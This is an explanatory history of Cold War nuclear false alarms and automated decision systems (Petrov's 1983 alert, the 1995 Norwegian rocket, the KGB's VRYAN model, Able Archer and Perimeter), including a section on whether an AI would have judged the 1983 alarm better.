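Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in command at the satellite control centre, about 70 km southwest of Moscow. He was 44 and had worked on the warning satellites as a technical specialist. A siren sounded, the word "Launch" appeared on the screen, and the computer rated the report as highly reliable. According to the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards him, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

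According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, Petrov telephoned his duty officer after the first report and said it was a false alarm. The system then reported four more launches and displayed "Missile attack", and he repeated that the alarm was false. He once told the Russian news agency TASS that he had made the call within two minutes. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in under five minutes, largely on a guess.

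Petrov gave several reasons over the years for reporting a false alarm. He had learned in training to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and he thought nobody would start a war with five. He knew that the system was new and had flaws. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut".

Another reason is harder to assess because Petrov's accounts of it varied. The satellites carried smaller telescopes that gave operators a wide-angle view in visible and infrared light, to supplement the computer's analysis. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical account from a Russian think tank, points out that Petrov sometimes said the operators' failure to see any missiles had helped him decide, and at other times said he was forbidden to use what they told him.

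Ground radar could add almost nothing in those first minutes. The Soviet warning radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. A missile from Montana takes about half an hour to arrive, so the radar screens would have been empty for roughly the first half of the flight whether or not the attack was real. In the World Economic Forum's account, technicians told Petrov that they could not find the missiles on radar, but this was hardly evidence of a false alarm so early in the supposed flight. Empty screens would have become very good evidence ten minutes later, still before the supposed impact.

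The Soviet Union also had over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and can in principle detect a launch almost at once. PIR Center says the main warning centre, the next level up, used them to check an alarm. According to Podvig's history, the radars never met expectations and played no significant part in early warning, so this check was probably weak.

Petrov's superiors already knew about the alarm when he told them it was false. An alert had gone automatically to the headquarters of the General Staff, according to Peace Magazine, and Petrov's later account suggests that officers there were calling him for more information. Popular accounts often say instead that he kept the alarm to himself. Vox's *35 years ago today, one man saved us from world-ending nuclear war* (2018), for example, says that he "did not report the incoming strike" and thereby prevented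 a nuclear war.

### Whether he prevented a nuclear war

Petrov could not launch anything, and his report was only the first human judgement in a long chain. A launch would have required at least these further steps:

1. The command centre of the early-warning forces accepts the alarm after comparing it with other sensors.
2. The command of the Air Defence Forces, then a separate service, accepts it as well.
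3. The General Staff judges the attack to be real and informs the defence minister and the supreme commander.
4. The leadership sends a preliminary command that makes the nuclear forces ready to retaliate.
5. The leaders either wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil or decide to fire on warning alone.
6. The launch order reaches the missile crews, who carry it out.

Experts disagree most about the fifth step. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Podvig said that the standard procedure was to wait for detonations. If the Soviet Union followed that procedure in 1983, the false alarm could have put its forces on alert but could not have led to a launch, because no warheads were going to explode. Blair, the former American launch officer, believed that Soviet leaders told of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to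 decide, would have chosen to retaliate.

Podvig's own history gives Blair's view some support. Podvig writes that Soviet planners in the early 1970s wanted a combined network of satellites and radars that would make launch on warning possible, but that the system's main task was to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate. Five missiles could not do that. Even a government willing to launch on warning would have risked little by waiting, unless its leaders thought the five were meant to kill them. So Podvig seems closer to the truth, although no public document settles what the leaders would have done that night.

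PIR Center goes further and calls the episode a routine moment that the media turned into a legend. It relies on Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, who says the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet connected to the system for controlling nuclear forces. He also says the crew was inexperienced and the effect took them by surprise. PIR Center adds that the rules required the duty officer to pass an alarm on and left its analysis to the main warning centre. Lata's statement about trial operation conflicts with Podvig, who says combat duty began in 1982, and with the report of an automatic alert to the General Staff. Lata may mean that commanders did not yet rely on the satellites, which is plausible for such a troubled system.

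Peace Magazine reported that the Russian government had neither acknowledged nor denied the event. PIR Center suggested in 2020 that a comment from defence ministry officials might have made interest in the story fade sooner, but considered one unnecessary. Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence units, was the first to mention the event publicly, in 1993.

Even so, Petrov's report probably mattered. The satellites' designers were proud that computers assessed the data instead of people, so it took some courage to contradict a computer that rated its own finding as highly reliable. His superiors knew less about the system's faults and were asking him what was happening. If he had confirmed the attack, the computer and an experienced officer would have appeared to agree, although the officer would only have been repeating the computer's result. His superiors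 might then have issued the preliminary command. American intelligence could have noticed Soviet forces preparing for war and advised a response.

The mistake also came at a bad time. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach the Soviet Union quickly. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that leaders in a crisis may be more inclined to launch when the signs of attack look credible. Petrov reduced that danger by making the signs look less credible, but nobody can say by how much. The evidence does not show that anyone with authority over nuclear weapons was moving towards a launch, and several people and sensors could still have caught the error after him.

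According to RFE/RL, Petrov's superiors first praised him and promised a reward, then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. Petrov believed the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists, and that investigators wanted a scapegoat. PIR Center disputes this and says he lost his post for disclosing the incident without permission. If Petrov was right, other officers had good reason at the next alarm to pass on whatever the computer reported and let someone else question it.

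### The Norwegian rocket

By January 1995 the Oko system was at full strength, with eight or nine satellites in high orbits and another in a fixed position over the Atlantic, but the alarm that month came from radar. American and Norwegian scientists had launched a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the Norwegian island of Andøya. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar in northwestern Russia detected the rocket but could not identify it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

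Norway had announced the launch in a letter from its foreign ministry dated 21 December 1994. The letter named the type of rocket, listed where its stages would fall and gave a launch window of almost four weeks, because the exact day depended on scientific conditions. Either the letter never reached the radar crews, or somebody filed it without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than usual. Andøya had already seen more than 600 launches, so another may not have seemed to need a special warning.

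On radar, the rocket closely resembled a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The burnt-out third stage then coasted into view, following the rest of the rocket at about the same distance and speed as a Trident's discarded first stage would follow the missile. The fourth stage climbed like a Trident on its second stage, and the rocket dropped its nosecone at about the right height and speed for a Trident. The article concludes that the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm for this combination.

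The rocket was alone and flying away from Russia, but it was crossing the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. Russian planners had considered an attack that would begin with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, to blind Russian radars and hide the missiles that followed. A single Trident missile on that course could have been the start of such an attack.

Satellites and radars then helped to clear the alert. The satellites had a good view of the American silos and detected no launches, which was evidence against an attempt to blind the radars before a land-based attack. They could not rule out a submarine attack, because Russia had no reliable way to detect missiles launched from the Atlantic and Pacific. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) says the radars tracked the rocket until it passed its highest point, at 1,400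 km, and the alert ended after about ten minutes, when the rocket's path showed that it would not come down on Russia.

### How close it came to a decision

President Boris Yeltsin announced soon afterwards that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The briefcase, called Cheget, links the president with the defence minister and senior commanders in an emergency. Yeltsin said they had followed the rocket's path from beginning to end.

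Some Western writers treat the 1995 incident as the most dangerous moment of the nuclear age. Russia Matters, a website on American-Russian relations, collected their accounts alongside Russian ones. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, wrote that no leader had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, wrote that he believed senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch, but the Russian accounts in the collection do not confirm this.

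Several of those accounts describe a less serious event. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and activated the system all the way up to the briefcase. Within minutes officers had assessed the situation and ended the alert, which reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the defence ministry, saw no danger. But in 2014 the defence ministry's newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, wrote that the launch had put the world at risk of a nuclear exchange.

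Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. He thinks it probably got as far as the command centre of the warning forces, and finds it quite plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for the president the next day. There were motives for doing so. The war in Chechnya had made the army look weak, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system were also resisting a plan to put it under the missile forces, and an emergency showed how useful they were. These motives make exaggeration likely, but they do not prove that anyone staged the scene. Podvig gave the incident three out of ten when asked to rank it among Cold War alarms.

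Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, this would show only that the procedure for consulting him had begun, not that he was close to ordering a strike. Common Dreams takes a more alarmed view. It stresses that political tension was low in January 1995 and argues that Russia might have launched if the same alarm had come during a crisis.

### A person in 1983, more tracking in 1995

In 1983 the satellite system registered reflected light as missiles, and Petrov discounted the warning before any better data could arrive. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a large rocket, but its computers misidentified the type. Further measurements corrected the error, and the satellites detected no launches from the American silos, which was a separate reason to doubt that an attack had begun. The 1995 case is therefore a better example of machines helping to calm an alarm, although machines had also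 started it and people had to choose to wait.

Waiting for more data was harder in 1995 than in 1983. A Trident missile launched from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it, and tracking the rocket took about ten minutes. If the rocket had been part of an attack, the leaders might not have received the final tracking result until Moscow was being destroyed. The missiles reported in 1983 would have taken half an hour to arrive, which left time to wait for radar. More data can resolve an alarm only if they arrive before leaders feel forced to act, and the time available depends on where the missile starts.

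### Whether an AI would have judged better

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings has argued that an AI system in charge during the 1983 alarm might have started a nuclear war. It would have learned the doctrine of the time, partly from imaginary scenarios, and he thinks that doctrine called for immediate retaliation against almost any attack. Such a system, or a different officer, would probably have treated the five missiles as a possible strike on the Soviet leadership or misread the situation in some other way. O'Hanlon credits Petrov's instinct and basic humanity for the better decision.

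His example gives the AI a power that Petrov never had. At worst, an AI in Petrov's position could have sent a wrong report up the same chain of command, where others might have caught the error. O'Hanlon's account of the doctrine is also disputed, as Podvig's view of the fifth step shows. Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was consistent with his Soviet military training. He had learned that an American attack would be massive, and the alarm showed only five missiles. An AI trained on the same teaching could have rejected the alarm for the same reason. But if the clouds had produced 200 flashes, this reasoning would have pointed both Petrov and the AI towards the wrong answer.

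AI could have been given the narrower task of telling missiles from reflections, but it would have had little relevant data to learn from. Nobody had an example of a real attack. Podvig thinks the early satellites were tested on launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which would have given a learning system some real exhaust plumes. But the satellites began watching the operational missile fields only in early 1981, so by September 1983 they had passed through about five equinoxes, the seasons when sun, clouds and satellite could line up in this way. On most of those days the clouds would not have produced the reflection. The system would have had very few examples of the effect that fooled the computer, perhaps none, and might well have labelled the flashes as missiles with great confidence, as the rule-based software did.

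An AI's designers would also have had to decide how sure it must be before reporting an attack. Suppose they considered a missed attack 99 times as bad as a false alarm. To minimize expected harm, the system should report an attack whenever it estimates the chance of one at more than 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If they considered the two errors equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. Two systems with the same data and estimate could therefore give opposite reports. Petrov weighed the two errors himself on the night, whereas an AI's engineers would have chosen the threshold years earlier, perhaps without considering a warning of just five missiles.

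Better sensors would have helped far more than better analysis of one satellite's data. In 1984 the Soviet Union placed a warning satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it viewed the American silos from a different angle. Sunlight was unlikely to trigger false alarms from both this satellite and one in a high orbit at the same moment. Engineers also changed the software and hardware to filter out reflected sunlight. Because the satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, the Soviet Union built up a detailed record of clouds, sunlight and other natural effects. That record would be excellent training data for an AI system today, but most of it did not exist in 1983.

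Some of this doesn't require machine learning. American satellites compared each bright spot with images taken ten seconds before and after, since a missile moves much more than a cloud in that time. A fixed rule could also have warned Petrov that his satellite was pointed almost straight towards the sun. Petrov also knew that the military had rushed the system into service. An AI could have used that knowledge only if somebody had recorded it and let the AI weigh it against the computer's own rating.

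O'Hanlon allows that a very good AI might have favoured restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people would. According to the World Economic Forum, some experts at RAND workshops on the future of nuclear weapons hoped the same of AI in the distant future. Others worried that an enemy could corrupt the training data, for example by deliberately behaving oddly to set false precedents. One officer's correct decision doesn't show whether people or AI would be more reliable, since a different officer on that shift might have confirmed the attack.

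Extra context can make an automated warning system more accurate, but it can also cause errors. In 1995 a system that matched radar tracks against foreign launch notices could have shown the officers at Olenegorsk within seconds that Norway had announced a four-stage rocket from Andøya. It still should not have dismissed the alarm outright, because an attacker could announce a research launch as cover. In 1983 Soviet leaders feared an American surprise attack, and the KGB was using a computer model to estimate the danger. An AI that treated those fears as evidence would have been more likely to classify the five missiles as real than one that analysed only the light from Montana.

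## The KGB computer model that estimated the danger of attack

From 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used a computer model to estimate Soviet strength relative to the United States. Its analysts assumed that a decisive American lead might tempt the United States to launch a surprise nuclear attack, so a falling score would serve as a warning. The model was an early case of nuclear decision support because it was used to judge whether the United States was likely to attack at all, whereas warning satellites and radars look for missiles already in flight. It was automated but not AI. Specialists apparently chose the factors and their weights, and no public account describes it learning from data.

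Most of what is publicly known about the model comes from one American document, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The government declassified much of the report in 2015, and the National Security Archive (2015) considered it far more substantive than earlier accounts by the CIA and the National Security Agency. But the report's information about the model was secondhand. American intelligence had learned the details only in the spring of 1987, from sources whose identities censors have blacked out, and the board listed no interviews with Soviet officials.

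The board calls the model VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". RYAN, the same name without "surprise", usually means the worldwide effort to collect signs of such an attack. The KGB began that effort in 1981, two years after the model went into service.

### A single score for Soviet power

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to measure changes in what Soviet strategists called the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of military, economic and political power between the two sides. The KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without such a model, and the Politburo approved.

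According to the board, the model used a database of 40,000 weighted elements, which its software continually re-evaluated. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The board did not know what the individual elements were, but had heard that they reflected the factors Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. The software combined everything into one number for Soviet power, on a scale where American power was fixed at 100.

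| Score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 100 | Combined American power, by definition |
| 70 | A desirable margin for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

Some KGB officers had at first expected new technology to raise the Soviet score gradually. Instead it fell.

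A score like this depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a model had only two elements, with Soviet military strength at 90% of the American level and Soviet economic strength at 30%. With equal weights, the score would be (90 + 30)/2 = 60, which the KGB's experts would have considered safe. If the economy counted for three quarters of the total, the score would be 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45. If it counted for five sixths, the score would be 40, the critical threshold, even though neither Soviet military nor economic strength had changed.

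The model's weights were also questionable because they were drawn from the Second World War. Factories and manpower decided that war over several years, but a nuclear exchange could be over before any factory made a difference. A country's main protection against a first strike is its second-strike force. The board cites American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. That shortfall was alarming for Soviet planners, but about 1,500 warheads would still have hit their enemies.

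The report gives more than one version of what would happen if the score fell below 40. In one, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. In another, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks. Censors have removed the source of this second claim. A headline in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* says the program helped the country "decide when to launch a nuclear war", but the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had made any contingency plan based on it.

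Soviet military doctrine held that the side to launch a massed nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming advantage. A leader who believed both the doctrine and a score of 39 might have concluded that waiting was riskier than attacking a country more than twice as strong.

### How expected threats became reported evidence

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made the search for signs of such an attack the KGB's top priority. The staff assigned to write the instructions asked for more time and did not get it, and some officers abroad thought the instructions were poorly conceived.

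Many of the instructions concerned obvious subjects, such as NATO's war plans and the aircraft from which the president would command. Moscow also made stranger requests, for information on the flow of money and gold on Wall Street and on the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because rich people would hide their valuables before a war. It later asked its London station to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing, which the KGB had never required before.

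None of the political officers working on these reports in London believed that an attack was coming, and two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They supplied alarming material anyway because Moscow kept demanding it. The board gives several examples from March 1984. The station cabled Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England, and marked it "of strategic importance", a label it had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. Blood drives were on the list of signs, so the station reported a local appeal for donors, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. KGB officers abroad usually left out their sources, so readers in Moscow might not know that a report had come from a newspaper.

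The board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a station would send a suspicious sign in nine out of ten fortnights before an attack, and headquarters assumes it would do so in only one out of twenty peaceful fortnights. Headquarters should then multiply the odds of an attack by 0.90/0.05 = 18 for each report. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, reports from four stations in the same fortnight raise them to 18⁴ to 10,000, or about 10 to 1 in favour of an attack. But if officers also send signs in nine out of ten peaceful fortnights, because Moscow insists on having some, the correct multiplier is 1 and the odds should stay at 1 to 10,000. Like two American screens fed by one faulty chip, the four stations are not independent, because they are all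 answering the same telegram.

It is uncertain how much these reports affected the model's score. The board writes that even innocuous items were entered into the database. Still, if all 40,000 elements had equal weight, each would account for only 0.0025% of the total, so an appeal for blood donors could hardly have changed the score. Economic and military figures were probably the main reason it fell to 45. The cycle was likely stronger among the people who read the cables. One of them was Andropov, who had ordered the search himself and, after becoming Soviet leader in November 1982, led the Politburo that received its results. The model could also have influenced the search. In a 1988 estimate, American intelligence analysts considered it possible that the model's results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

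### Able Archer and Soviet readiness

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) retells the exercise's fictional war, in which fighting that began in Yemen drew in the superpowers, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway then fell to a Soviet offensive. In a change from earlier exercises, staffs tried out new release procedures and moved their forces, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads.

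The National Security Archive points out that features of NATO's exercises that autumn matched Soviet intelligence's indicators of preparation for a nuclear attack. It is hard to tell a rehearsal from real preparations with a checklist of such indicators, because a good rehearsal includes the same steps.

Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. The board reported that they grounded ordinary flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft available as possible, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Some units were at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock and had priority targets. Viktor Yesin, who was then in the land-based missile forces, said in an interview published in the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) that he never got close to launching. American intelligence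 detected no large-scale preparations for war, and the alert was over by 11 November.

The dates suggest that KGB reports about the exercise did not cause the alert. Moscow's telegram asking its stations to check American bases in Europe went out on 8 or 9 November, at least four days after the flights had stopped. The historian Gordon Barrass wrote that the exercise began on 2 November, which would make the alert look like a reaction to something the Soviets had just seen. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), a letter first published in the journal *Survival*, corrects him using an American air force report. The board thinks the Soviets expected the exercise to fall between 3 and 11 November, so commanders probably planned their precautions around those dates. The commanders had also received a new readiness directive in October, which apparently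 led the air force in Poland to arm its aircraft faster.

The model is an even less likely cause. The Politburo received the model's results once a month, and they concerned the strength of whole countries, which a five-day exercise could hardly change. At most, the falling score and two years of RYAN instructions had made Soviet officials more ready to believe that an exercise might be cover for an attack.

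### The American alert that did not happen

Officers of the US Air Forces in Europe noticed part of the Soviet alert. Their intelligence chief, Leonard Perroots, recommended leaving American readiness as it was, and the Americans did not raise their alert. If they had, Soviet officers looking for signs of an attack would have had a real sign to report. The Soviets might then have taken more precautions, which the Americans could have seen as confirmation of hostile intentions.

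The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests that Perroots, like Petrov, may have prevented an accidental nuclear war by ignoring a warning. The board also thinks he was right, but calls his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Nobody had told him that the Soviets might fear the exercise was a cover for a real attack, and the full extent of their alert became clear only two weeks after the exercise ended. When he retired in 1989 as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he sent the board and others a letter complaining that American intelligence had never dealt properly with the episode.

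His restraint removed one way the alert could have grown, but this does not mean he prevented a war. Leaders in Washington and Moscow would still have had to make several worse decisions before a war began. No machine deserves credit for preventing one either. The American system of warning indicators raised no alarm about the Soviet preparations, which was an intelligence failure but probably helped to keep both sides calm.

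### How serious the war scare was

American intelligence agencies at first dismissed the Soviet talk of war as propaganda. In May and August 1984 they told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". One reason was that the Soviet government wanted to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Europe, and frightening Western voters might help. It had also put only selected air units on alert, which seemed a weak response from a country expecting a nuclear attack. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, wondered why the Soviets had not raised their fears through diplomats if those fears were real.

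On the other side, some Soviet measures were costly or secret, and so made poor propaganda. In 1984 the army stopped lending its trucks and soldiers for the harvest, for the first time since 1968. The KGB's instructions became known in the West mainly because Oleg Gordievsky, its second-in-command in London, defected to Britain. American analysts concluded in 1985 that the Soviets had probably never meant such documents to leak.

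The board objected mainly to the certainty of the 1984 estimates. The United States would lose little by treating Soviet leaders as afraid if they were not. But if it wrongly assumed they were bluffing, it might keep holding exercises that made war more likely. The possibility that the fear was real therefore deserved attention even if it seemed unlikely. This is a good argument for cautious exercises, but it is not evidence of what Soviet leaders believed.

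Some historians think the board and later writers have exaggerated the danger. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the Soviet Union and its allies observed Able Archer calmly and that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. Mark Kramer, a historian at Harvard, also thinks the episode was not a crisis. Even Unredacted's *War Scare* (2013), which takes the danger seriously, concedes that critics were partly justified in complaining that writers kept reusing "the same scanty evidence".

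Miles's statement about RYAN seems to contradict the board, which says the model went into service in 1979. Both can be true if the model was already comparing national strength while the KGB was still building the organisation that would interpret its field reports. The board's account supports this reading, because it says that early in 1984, after Able Archer, the KGB assigned 50 officers to a new section to process RYAN information.

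Soviet documents published since 2015 show that the fear was at least partly real. They include Andropov's 1981 speech, from the KGB archive in Ukraine, and a September 1984 letter in which Viktor Chebrikov, by then head of the KGB, repeated that its most important task was not to miss a real threat of nuclear attack. The National Security Archive concludes from such material that senior people in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". In an earlier collection, the Archive argued that the Soviets were both genuinely afraid and, in Reagan's phrase, "huffing and puffing". That is probably right for the early 1980s as a whole. But Miles has the better case that Soviet leaders did not think an attack was coming in the second week of November 1983, since moving some weapons and grounding aircraft are sensible precautions even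 for a commander who thinks an attack very unlikely.

### When trust in indicators means waiting

A government that fears a surprise attack can respond by preparing to strike first, but it can also look harder for signs and hold fire as long as it finds none. The KGB assumed that NATO would need seven to ten days between deciding to attack and attacking. A leader who believed this, and trusted his officers to notice the preparations, could afford to wait. Without that trust he would have had to depend on satellites and radar. By Soviet calculations, NATO's new Pershing II missiles in West Germany would cut the warning time for Moscow to about eight minutes. (The Soviets had overestimated the missile's range, and it could not in fact reach Moscow.)

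The rule that stations must report even when they found nothing made sense, because regular reports of no suspicious signs were evidence of peace, while a missing report could mean either that all was calm or that nobody had looked. In practice, the London station often failed to send its fortnightly reports and had to be reminded. Officers under pressure to find something also sent newspaper stories instead of honestly reporting that nothing was happening.

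There is some evidence that the lack of warning signs eventually calmed Soviet leaders. The board suggests that they may have begun to reconsider by late 1984, partly because the attack they had expected for more than two years had not come and the huge search had presumably produced no solid proof of preparations. Other possible reasons it gives include economic trouble and the failure to stop NATO's missiles.

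The model could also have encouraged patience, since a score of 45 was still above the critical threshold. But a falling score is less reassuring than a steady one, because a leader who expects to be weaker next year may decide it is safer to act now.

### Whether any leader acted on the score

The board wrote that it was "not clear" how much the model drove the Politburo's thinking. Only a few Politburo members took part in discussions of security, and censors have blacked out part of the board's passage about them. The public record contains no monthly report from the model, no list of its weights and no score for November 1983. The board suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the model because almost all of them had trained as engineers and would have respected a number that looked scientific. Such trust would have been automation bias, but the board's explanation is a guess about the leaders'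 character.

The Soviet leaders' actions in 1984 suggest that the score had limited influence. It stood only five points above the critical threshold, yet in September the leaders removed the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, who had been among the loudest to warn of an American attack. In November they agreed to resume arms talks without waiting for NATO to withdraw its new missiles. Perhaps nobody important paid attention to the score, or perhaps those who did took it as a reason to negotiate. By then the KGB was also losing interest in RYAN. In January 1985 the acting head of its London station tried to discuss RYAN with a senior friend in Moscow, who answered with a swear word.

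## The Soviet automated retaliation system and the claim that it calmed leaders

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a system that could order a nuclear counterattack after an American strike had killed the country's leaders. Western writers usually call it Dead Hand. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Most writers treat it as a doomsday machine, but some argue that it made nuclear war less likely, because a leader who is certain of retaliation does not have to decide within minutes whether an alarm is real.

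Almost everything the public knows about Perimeter comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers. The best-known source is Valery Yarynich, a colonel and communications specialist who was ordered in 1984 to get the troubled system working. In the early 1990s he cautiously shared details with Bruce Blair, who then described the system in the New York Times article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). The American journalist David Hoffman also drew on Yarynich for his history *The Dead Hand* (2009), and wrote about him in West Hawaii Today (2012) after his death. Blair's and Hoffman's accounts are therefore not fully independent, although Blair also cited other Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials who confirmed key details.

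### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners feared "decapitation", an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman said the United States had encouraged this fear. A directive that President Carter signed in 1980 made the Soviet leadership a target, and Pentagon officials leaked that part so Moscow would know. In Hoffman's account, NATO's planned Pershing II missiles added to the fear, because the Kremlin expected them to reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Blair says planners devised the retaliation system in the 1970s, so the directive and the missiles may have sped up the project without starting it.

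Perimeter could not order a launch until somebody switched it on. In Blair's account, the General Staff did this by sending a special radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the missile unlock codes, which the station did not otherwise have. Hoffman says the Soviet leader would switch the system on after a warning that a strike was imminent. Both accounts may be right if the leader gave the order and the General Staff transmitted it.

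Once switched on, the system used sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as a flash, a shock in the ground, radiation or a change in air pressure. It also checked whether the station had lost contact with the General Staff. Both conditions had to be met. If there had been explosions but the lines still worked, the leaders were probably alive and could decide for themselves. If the lines had failed without any explosions, the cause might be a broken cable.

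If both conditions held, the station could send a complete launch order, including the codes, through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets launched automatically and flew over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order by radio to the nuclear missiles below. The missiles then fired without any action by their crews. The order could therefore get through even if the attack had destroyed command posts and cables on the ground.

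The Soviet Union tested the system's launch relay on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated the radio station, which sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and at first seemed unremarkable. The test showed that the relay worked but could not show how the sensors would perform in a real nuclear attack. KPBS (2009), an American public radio station, dates the system to 1984, while Hoffman says it went on combat duty in 1985.

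### How much of it was automatic

The accounts disagree most about the people between the sensors and the rockets. Hoffman describes three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground. They had the power to launch if all three conditions on a checklist were met: the system was on, they had lost contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and there was evidence of nuclear strikes. Blair mentions only a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures", and calls the rest totally automated. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in Wired, describes a single man in a bunker with a launch button.

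The number of officers matters less than whether they had the authority to refuse a launch. Officers with that authority might doubt the sensors, as Petrov doubted the satellite warning in 1983, but those who only operated equipment would have to disobey their instructions in order to stop a launch.

Soviet engineers also designed a version that needed no crew. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews made for the Pentagon, includes the testimony of Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer. He said he and his staff had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets by itself if the sensors detected an attack and the leaders were dead or cut off. The director of his institute and the Communist Party official responsible for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice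 of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger, in Surikov's words, "was never realized".

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several interviewees contradicted Surikov, saying the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger, to be switched on only in a crisis. General Andrian Danilevich agreed with Surikov and said the military had explored such systems but stopped developing them because it found them too dangerous and unreliable.

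Most likely, the Soviet Union automated the sensors and the relay, kept a crew in between, and abandoned the design that had no crew. Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own work, and his account agrees with Hoffman's. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners drew up plans for full automation but thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. The names add to the confusion because Hoffman uses "Dead Hand" for the fully automatic design and "Perimeter" for the system with a crew, while most writers use both names for the same system. The Moscow Times (2020), for example, gives both names to a system that would trigger launches automatically. None of this is certain, because the witnesses were recalling secret work from years earlier, and the record of Surikov's interview is a summary Hines wrote from notes.

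### The argument that it made leaders more patient

Thompson's article gave the system a peaceful purpose. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), he had interviewed former Soviet arms officials and used American defence documents. Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, quotes his conclusion that the Soviets had designed Perimeter to keep "an overeager Soviet military or civilian leader from launching prematurely during a crisis". The argument has three premises:

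1. Leaders launch on warning because they fear that an attack will destroy their ability to retaliate.
2. Assured retaliation removes that fear.
3. Leaders without that fear can wait to find out whether a doubtful alarm is real.

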